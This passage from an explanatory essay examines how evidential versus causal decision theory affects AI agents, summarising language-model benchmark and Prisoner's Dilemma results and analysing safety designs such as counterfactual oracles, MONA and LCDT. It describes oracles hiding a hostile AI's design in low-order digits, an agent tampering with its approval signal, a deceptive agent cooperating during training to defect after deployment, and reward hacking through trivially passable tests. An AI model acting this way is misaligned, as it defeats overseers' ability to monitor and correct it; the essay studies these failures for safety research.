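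Another common learner, softmax, gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities, so it can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. Under the best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, the agent goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if its randomness declined slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this learner almost surely never converges. The problem's only ratifiable policy mixes the actions evenly, but a learner that comes close to an even mix gets pushed away again.

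Both the ratifiability theorem and the failures concern learners that assign values to actions. Other researchers, cited by Bell and colleagues, have studied learners that assign values directly to policies, and have usually found that these converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner compares the 10 it earns when it always takes one box with the 5 it earns when it always takes both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also argues for evaluating policies more directly. Its agent, implemented for simple Newcomb-like problems, plans for the worst case among several models of its environment.

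The source of the reward can also determine which theory a system appears to follow. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, where the score is the overseer's estimate of expected utility. Suppose the overseer scores each choice in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the boxes, and looks only at the choice. An overseer who uses CDT gives the higher score to taking both boxes, while an overseer who uses EDT gives it to taking only one. The agent's choice causes its score, so an agent that knows how the overseer scores choices will choose whatever the overseer favours, whether the agent itself follows CDT or EDT.

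### Models that learn from their own outputs

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a series. An engineer can make it act by having it predict what an expert would do next and then carrying out the predicted action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows that this can go wrong because the model wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about its task.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The training data come from experts who know where it is and choose the right door 90% of the time. A model trained on this data does not know where the prize is, so it first outputs "left" or "right" with equal probability. Suppose it outputs "left". In the training data, an expert's choice of the left door meant a 90% chance that the prize was there, so a model that conditions on its own output now assigns that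 probability to the left door. If it gets no feedback and happens to output "left" again, the probability rises to

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8%

although the true chance is still 50%.

The remedy is to treat each action as an intervention once the model has produced it. Let θ be the hidden fact, here the location of the prize. When the model conditions on everything, it updates its beliefs about θ by multiplying two sets of factors:

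P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(action | θ, earlier history) × ∏ P(observation | θ, earlier history)

Treating the actions as interventions removes the first product. The model then learns about θ only from the results of its actions, so its belief about the prize stays at 50% until it gets feedback.

This requires causal knowledge, because the model must distinguish its own actions from the other items in the series. Ortega and colleagues therefore train it with two kinds of signal. A teacher shows the model what the expert would have done at each action, and the model learns observations from what actually happened. The researchers add that conditioning does no harm if no hidden factor influenced both the actions and the observations in the data, and that many practical tasks may be largely unaffected.

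The model in the example has a false belief, which is different from following EDT. An EDT agent that knew its first output was random would keep its belief about the prize at 50%, because it would know that the location had no influence on the output. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the box, and ignoring it would make the agent's beliefs less accurate.

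The remedy also treats more actions as interventions than sequential CDT does. The causal agent of Everitt and colleagues intervenes on its next action but still treats its past actions as evidence about the hidden state. An agent that has just petted the kitten has reason to suspect that it has the parasite, if the parasite affects its behaviour. Similarly, a program that has just cooperated with an exact copy of itself has good reason to think that the copy cooperated too. A system trained to treat all of its past actions as interventions would ignore the evidence in both cases.

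Ordinary language models are sequence models that condition on the preceding text, including their own outputs, but this does not determine how they choose between options. When asked about Newcomb's problem, such a model could still write out a causal argument and take both boxes.

### What language models say

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) presents multiple-choice questions that measure how well language models understand such problems and which answers they favour. The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability. They have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one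 box, and have no agreed answer.

In 2024, models that did better on the capability questions were also more likely to favour one-boxing. So were models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This correlation across models does not show that better reasoning leads to EDT, since stronger models might have learned more from writers who favour one-boxing.

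Current models have little room to improve on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. In Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models again expressed attitudes more favourable to EDT.

A high EDT score does not imply that a model follows EDT rather than functional decision theory (FDT), because the two theories agree on most of the attitude questions examined so far. Cooper, who checked the questions, examined 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully favour the EDT answer. On 13 of them, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer, so a preference for FDT could not explain Opus 4.7's answers. One question resembles the smoking lesion problem, and Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. In Cooper's view, FDT would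 choose the equivalent of smoking, and so would EDT with the tickle defence.

Cooper left out another 16 questions because they also measure other things. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the model's published evaluations, gives one as an example. It asks whether an AI assistant must warn its user on noticing that a program she wrote will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also think the assistant has no such duty.

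An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, asked seven models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. Six also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six would smoke. This combination fits both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence, but the models could also be repeating popular answers from their training data. The test used only a few prompts, and their wording may have influenced the answers.

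The author then changed the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT values the choices as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

FDT gives the same figures, and taking both boxes is better under CDT at any stakes, so all three theories recommend it. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes. Grok calculated nearly the same figures but still took one box. The author considered this more principled, but none of the three theories supports it if the predictor is 99% accurate. Claude also kept to one box, and wrote that switching at low stakes would show it had never been a principled one-boxer. That is a mistake at 99% accuracy, because an EDT agent's answer should depend on the stakes. Under EDT and FDT, one box is better here only if the accuracy is above 99.95%. The prompt may not have specified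 the accuracy, so a model that assumed a perfect predictor could consistently take one box.

### What language models do

A model that recommends taking one box in an essay question may choose differently when it is playing a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Changing the similarity score changes what a model's choice would indicate about the other player but not what the choice causes, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of whether a model treats its action as evidence.

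| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never at 0% to always at 100%, and becomes complete at a similarity between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of decisions when similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Mixes at every level and rises slowly |

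When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The six models in the first row therefore behave like CDT agents in the ordinary game and like EDT agents when the other player is similar enough. An agent that always uses EDT would do the same, since in the ordinary game it may have no reason to think the other player's choice matches its own. GPT 5.4 mini behaves like a CDT agent throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates less with an exact match than with a fairly similar player, which neither theory predicts.

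The models' written reasoning partly supports this reading. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to look for 17 kinds of justification in it. The models' own gain was an important consideration in all scenarios, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models argued more often that similar players will make the same choice, up to 96% of the time. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice.

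The similarity score at which a model switches to cooperation depends on both its decision theory and how it interprets the score. With the payoffs from the earlier twin example, EDT cooperates above 75% if the score is the chance that the other player copies the model's choice, and the other player otherwise does the opposite. If the other player instead copies the choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold falls to 50%. Most of the models that addressed the point assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite. Two EDT agents could therefore make different choices at a stated similarity of 60%.

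Some results are hard to explain with any theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise, which an EDT agent would ignore if it knew where they came from. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. The test used to calculate the score made little difference. Cooperation was more consistent when the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, and they usually judged it to be high.

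These choices are closer to real behaviour than answers to a questionnaire, but the models may still treat the game as a textbook exercise. A model that defects at a stated similarity of 100% might be following CDT, or it might be treating the score as unreliable. The published attitude results concern Claude Opus 4.7, while the game used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so the studies do not show whether any one model acts on the theory favoured in its answers.

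Training on games could also change a model's behaviour without changing its stated view. The results on value-based learners suggest that a model rewarded for each choice against a copy of itself might learn to defect, if the copy's choices do not vary with the model's random exploration. But engineers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of outputs directly, and Bell and colleagues leave these methods to future research.

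### Why a causal model of the world does not settle the question

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that seems to support the view that capable agents must reason causally, whatever they say about Newcomb's problem. If an agent performs close to optimally across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, one can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. The better the agent performs, the more accurate the recovered model. The main theorem covers tasks in which the agent is told what has changed and its decision affects its utility without altering the other variables.

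A simplified version of the calorie program shows how the proof works. Suppose the program observes nothing about its users, and that it gets a utility of 1 for telling active users to eat more or inactive users to eat less. An experimenter tells it that each user has been made inactive with probability m, and otherwise left alone. If the proportion of users who are normally active is r, the program should recommend eating more as long as

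(1 − m) × r > 0.5

An observer raises m and finds that the program switches at 37.5%, so r = 0.5/0.625, or 80%. The observer can make similar changes to other variables and combinations of variables to work out how they depend on each other, and so which causal arrows connect them.

These interventions all change the environment, and none of them reveals whether the agent conditions or intervenes on its own decision. Richens and Everitt state the theorem for CIDs with a single decision, where an agent's observations block every back-door path, so EDT and CDT recommend the same actions, even after each change the experimenter makes. An EDT agent and a CDT agent with correct beliefs can therefore make identical choices in every version of the task, and the observer would recover the same causal model from both.

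A causal model is useful to an EDT agent too, because the agent needs to predict how its options will turn out after the environment changes, when old correlations may no longer hold. If someone disconnects the step counter in the calorie program from users' activity, an EDT agent has to know that a high count no longer indicates an active user. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent and a CDT agent can accept the same causal graph and disagree only about whether to count the association along its back-door path.

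To extend the theorem to environments with an open back-door path, one would first have to choose a standard of good performance. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is optimal if the standard is expected utility conditional on the action, but falls $1,000 short of optimal if the standard is expected utility under an intervention. Choosing either standard would therefore already decide whether agents should condition on their actions or treat them as interventions.

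## Safety arguments that rest on a missing causal path

Several proposals for safer AI systems are meant to remove a system's reason to influence something its designers want it to leave alone. Designers can justify such a proposal with a causal graph in which no path leads from the system's action, through the protected variable, to its reward. If the system treats its actions as evidence, it matters where the designers broke that path.

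### Two places to cut

To remove an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, a designer can cut the causal path before X, so that the action no longer affects X, or after X, so that X no longer affects the reward. For a causal agent the two cuts are equally good, because either one removes the incentive by the criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021.

For an EDT agent, the mixed measure can be nonzero only if the action is evidence about X and X has a causal effect on utility. Cutting the causal path from the action to X can leave the measure nonzero, because the action can still be evidence about X through a common cause. Cutting the causal path from X to utility makes the measure zero, however closely the action and X are correlated. Only the second cut therefore also constrains an EDT agent. This conclusion depends on accepting the mixed measure, which has no published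 theory behind it.

Newcomb's problem already contains a perfect cut of the first kind, yet the prediction is still an EDT agent's reason to take one box.

### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of her preferences. This cuts the causal path after the protected variable, her opinions. The posts may still change them, but the changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts she would like.

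A variant with invented numbers shows what the other cut would miss. Suppose the designers still reward real clicks, but only on the first post that each running copy of the program shows to a user. That post cannot change the opinions she already holds when she sees it. But other copies have been showing her posts for months. If those posts were political, she now clicks on 10% of political posts and 4% of apolitical ones. If they were apolitical, her opinions have not changed, and she clicks on 5% of political posts and 7% of apolitical ones.

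An EDT copy that can't see her history, and believes that all copies choose alike, estimates a 10% chance that she clicks on a political post and a 7% chance for an apolitical one, so it shows the political post. If the reward is instead a prediction of what she would have clicked on with her original opinions, the figures are 5% and 7%. EDT and CDT copies then both show the apolitical post, whatever the other copies did.

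Everitt and colleagues warn that, for the second cut to work, the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts on her opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post individually. Regularly retraining the model on recent clicks would restore the path, because posts would change opinions, opinions would change the recorded clicks, and those clicks would change later rewards. An EDT copy might take this effect on rewards into account even if its own posts came too late to enter the training data, because its choice would be evidence of what earlier copies had shown.

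### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues considered an oracle that earns a reward for being right. If someone asks it for next week's price of a stock, traders who see the answer may act on it and make it wrong. An answer can also make itself true. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The graph is

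Answer → World → Reward, together with Answer → Reward

so the oracle has an incentive to influence the world through its answer.

Stuart Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle in 2017 to remove an oracle's incentive to influence the world through its answers. After someone submits a question, a biased coin flip determines whether people read the answer. On heads, they read it, and the reward is zero whether or not it is right. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with what happened, giving a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. In the causal influence diagram, heads removes the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do so.

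The oracle's reward depends on its answer only if the coin lands tails, in which case the causal path from the answer is cut before it reaches the protected variable. An evidential oracle can therefore still have a reason to give a harmful answer. Because it answers before the toss, people will read that answer if the coin lands heads.

In this example with invented numbers, someone asks the oracle whether a bank will fail. Many copies of the oracle answer the same question elsewhere, each with its own coin, and investors read enough of their answers to react. If the copies all say the bank will fail, it has a 95% chance of failing. If they all say it will survive, it has a 10% chance of failing. The table gives the chance that one unread oracle is right.

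| | Copies say "fail" | Copies say "survive" |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle says "fail" | 95% | 10% |
| Oracle says "survive" | 5% | 90% |

An evidential oracle that expects its copies to answer as it does sees a 95% chance of being right if it predicts failure and a 90% chance if it predicts survival, so it predicts failure. Its copies do the same, and the bank probably fails, though it probably would have survived if they had all predicted survival. The oracle's own unread answer has no effect on the bank, so the instrumental control incentive is zero. The mixed measure is 1.7, which is 0.85 times 2. The probability of failure is 85 percentage points higher given that the oracle predicts failure than given that it predicts survival, and an oracle that has predicted failure gets 2 more reward if the bank fails than if it survives.

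A causal oracle takes the copies' answers as given. If it assigns probability p to their saying "fail", it expects the bank to fail with probability

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

It predicts failure if this is above one half, which requires p above about 47%. A causal oracle can therefore also help ruin the bank, but only if it already expects the others to predict failure. The evidential oracle predicts failure because that outcome is slightly easier to predict.

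That small difference also makes the evidential oracle's choice sensitive to how closely the copies follow it. Suppose the copies give the oracle's answer with probability c and otherwise say "survive" regardless of its answer. Predicting failure is then right with probability 0.10 + 0.85c, and predicting survival is right with probability 0.90, so the oracle predicts failure only if c is above about 0.94.

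The designers could avoid the problem by using one coin for all the copies. If it landed tails, nobody would read any of the answers, so the copies' answers would not affect the bank either. This would close the back-door path as well as the direct one, but it would require control over every copy that people consult.

### Oracles that coordinate without communicating

Armstrong himself described a more dangerous version of the problem in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two counterfactual oracles each hide in their answers the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. Each can put the design in the least significant digits of its answer, which reduces accuracy only slightly. If the coins leave one answer unread, and reading the other leads to the hostile AI, the unread oracle receives the maximum reward.

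A causal oracle gains nothing by making this offer, because its own message can benefit only the other oracle. An oracle that expects the other to reason as it does may make it, since including the design is then evidence that the other has included one too. Armstrong says that whether such oracles would do this depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the security around them. He argues similarly that several low-bandwidth oracles, which can give only very short answers, could each supply a piece of the design.

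A reply to the post describes a failure that does not require this kind of agreement. One oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world in which it is switched off. Both sets of predictions encode the same hostile AI, which would manipulate markets and harvests to make the predictions come true. In the world the first oracle simulates, the second oracle's predictions are enough to create this AI, so the first oracle's predictions are correct. The second oracle's predictions are correct for the same reason, since the first oracle's predictions create the AI in the world it simulates. The commenter concludes that neither short-sightedness nor causal reasoning solves the problem. The example shows that such a pair of predictions would be consistent, but it does not explain why the oracles would arrive at that pair instead of a harmless one.

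The same commenter suggests that each oracle should predict what would happen if its algorithm gave no answer anywhere, including in other oracles' simulations of it. Suppose the bank would have a 15% chance of failing if no oracle gave an answer. Each copy would then predict that the bank would survive, and the chance of failure would be 10%. The commenter compares this to pausing a simulation whenever anyone in it calculates the millionth digit of pi, and changing the result to 7. The oracle must recognise its own algorithm wherever it occurs, which is one of the obstacles that Soares and Fallenstein described.

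None of this refutes the graphical theorem. *a note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* uses oracles to illustrate the difference between a result and its application. The safety results hold within their models, but they "fall apart" once one considers acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without causal contact.

### A training method that ignores later rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a system to take an action so that it can exploit a flaw in its reward several steps later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method to prevent this. Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets the score by predicting how useful the action will be, without observing its consequences.

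In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code.

Farquhar and colleagues also use the 2021 criterion to prove that an agent trained with MONA has no control incentive on later states or rewards. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward that counts towards the agent's utility. Under MONA, actions still affect later states, but later rewards no longer count, so the path ends before it reaches a utility node. The path is cut after the protected variables, so the mixed measure on them is also zero for an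 evidential agent. Farquhar and colleagues call the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks a special case of MONA.

An overseer who predicts well will more often approve actions that turn out well, so approval will be correlated with later outcomes. This correlation is harmless as long as the outcomes do not cause the approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome and bases the score on it, there is again a causal path from outcome to approval. Farquhar and colleagues list ways of setting the score, ranging from pure prediction to running the whole task and copying ordinary training. The last of these would remove the safety benefit entirely. In an experiment with loan applications, approval that depended on outcomes allowed multi-step exploitation to return, even though the agent was trained on one step at a time.

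The theorem covers later states, but an evidential agent may also care about earlier ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at each step of a task an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to tamper with the approval system, which adds 3 units to the next step's approval. A causal agent trained with MONA does not tamper, because the gain goes to a later step. An EDT agent that can't see whether it tampered at the previous step, and believes it makes the same choice at every step, expects 3 − 1 = 2 units if it tampers and nothing if it does not. It tampers because doing so is evidence that it tampered at the previous step, which it cannot change but which affects its reward. Its tampering also raises the next step's approval as a side effect, which the theorem was meant to prevent.

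MONA's training would not obviously teach this behaviour, since trying both actions at the same step shows only that tampering loses 1 unit. A model could still have learned such reasoning in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly write that MONA removes an incentive created by reinforcement learning but does not guarantee that the model will never exploit its reward over several steps. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

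### An agent that ignores its influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which grew out of Evan Hubinger's work on short-sighted agents, proposes making the cut inside the agent's reasoning. An agent using "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT) reasons like a CDT agent, but first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. Deceiving someone means influencing what they decide, so an agent that believes it has no such influence should see no reason to try.

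In one of the post's test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or already deployed. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the episode. Defecting after deployment earns 4, and cooperating only moves the agent to the next stage. An agent that plans ahead has reason to cooperate sometimes, hoping to reach deployment. An LCDT agent does not think its action can affect the overseer, so it always defects, and the overseer can discover the problem during training.

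LCDT cuts the causal path before the protected variable. One commenter notes that, in CID terms, this removes the instrumental control incentive on other agents' decisions. The commenter adds that the counterfactual oracle breaks the first link in the chain from an answer to human decisions, while LCDT breaks the last one. Making the same cut in an EDT agent's graph would not be enough, because the agent's choice could still be evidence about the decisions of its copies. LCDT avoids this by also intervening on the action, so it depends on the agent actually reasoning causally.

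LCDT does not solve the bank problem even for causal agents. An unread oracle has no causal influence on its copies, so LCDT has no link to cut, and the oracle still predicts failure if it expects its copies to. If an ordinary oracle is instead read by all the investors, and they react as before, LCDT makes it assume that they react to a fixed prior guess at its answer instead of to the answer itself. It then puts the chance of failure at 0.10 + 0.85p, where p is the prior probability that it will say "fail", and again predicts failure when p is above 47%. The forecast therefore depends on the prior, and the post says that it is not clear how to compute one, though it also says that the prior has no effect in its own test problems.

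According to the post, an LCDT agent also can't usefully ask a human to open a door, and is indifferent between all its answers if its reward comes only through a person's approval. The post therefore mainly suggests using LCDT agents to simulate other systems. Someone also has to mark which parts of the agent's model are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts and none of them is marked as an agent, the LCDT agent may still deceive that person.

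Commenters raised two further objections:

- **Changing what a decision does.** Suppose a person must press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind them. The agent has not influenced which button she presses, but it has reversed the effect of her choice. LCDT doesn't rule this out.
- **Changing which options exist.** Suppose a person is flying a kite, and the agent considers burning it. LCDT requires the agent to believe that burning the kite would not change what the person does. The agent must then believe either that burning the kite does nothing or that she would go on flying a kite that no longer exists.

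Defenders of LCDT accepted the second result but argued that the agent would still learn from an accurate model and would use the distorted one only when choosing. The critic replied that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output anyway. A simulator with no other powers might do little damage this way, but the example makes LCDT look unsuitable for an agent that acts freely in the world.

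### When the causal verdict still holds

All these failures require a connection between the agent's choice and the world besides the choice's effects. If there are no predictors, copies or unobserved shared causes, then once the agent has taken its observations into account, its action is evidence only about what the action affects. Either cut then removes the incentive for an EDT agent as well as for a CDT agent. For example, if only one oracle forecasts the bank's future, its unread answer gives the oracle no information beyond the question and the data it has already seen. So under either theory, the oracle predicts whatever is more likely to happen if nobody publishes a forecast.

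Shared causes are also harmless when the agent observes them. Two different forecasting programs may give similar answers because both have read the same accounts from the bank, but neither gets any more information about the bank from its own answer. Two copies of one program are a different case if neither can predict its own answer before giving it, because each copy's answer is then evidence about the other's. Even then, the connection may be too weak to change the agent's choice, as when the oracle's copies follow it less than 94% of the time.

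A designer who relies on the first cut therefore has to know both how the system's reward works and how people will use the system. A graph of one oracle can be correct when the designers draw it but stop supporting the safety argument when a customer starts a second copy. The designer also cannot assume that the system will reason causally, since several current language models cooperate with players they are told are similar to themselves. The second cut avoids this dependence for the variable it protects, but the designer still has to check everything else that affects the reward.
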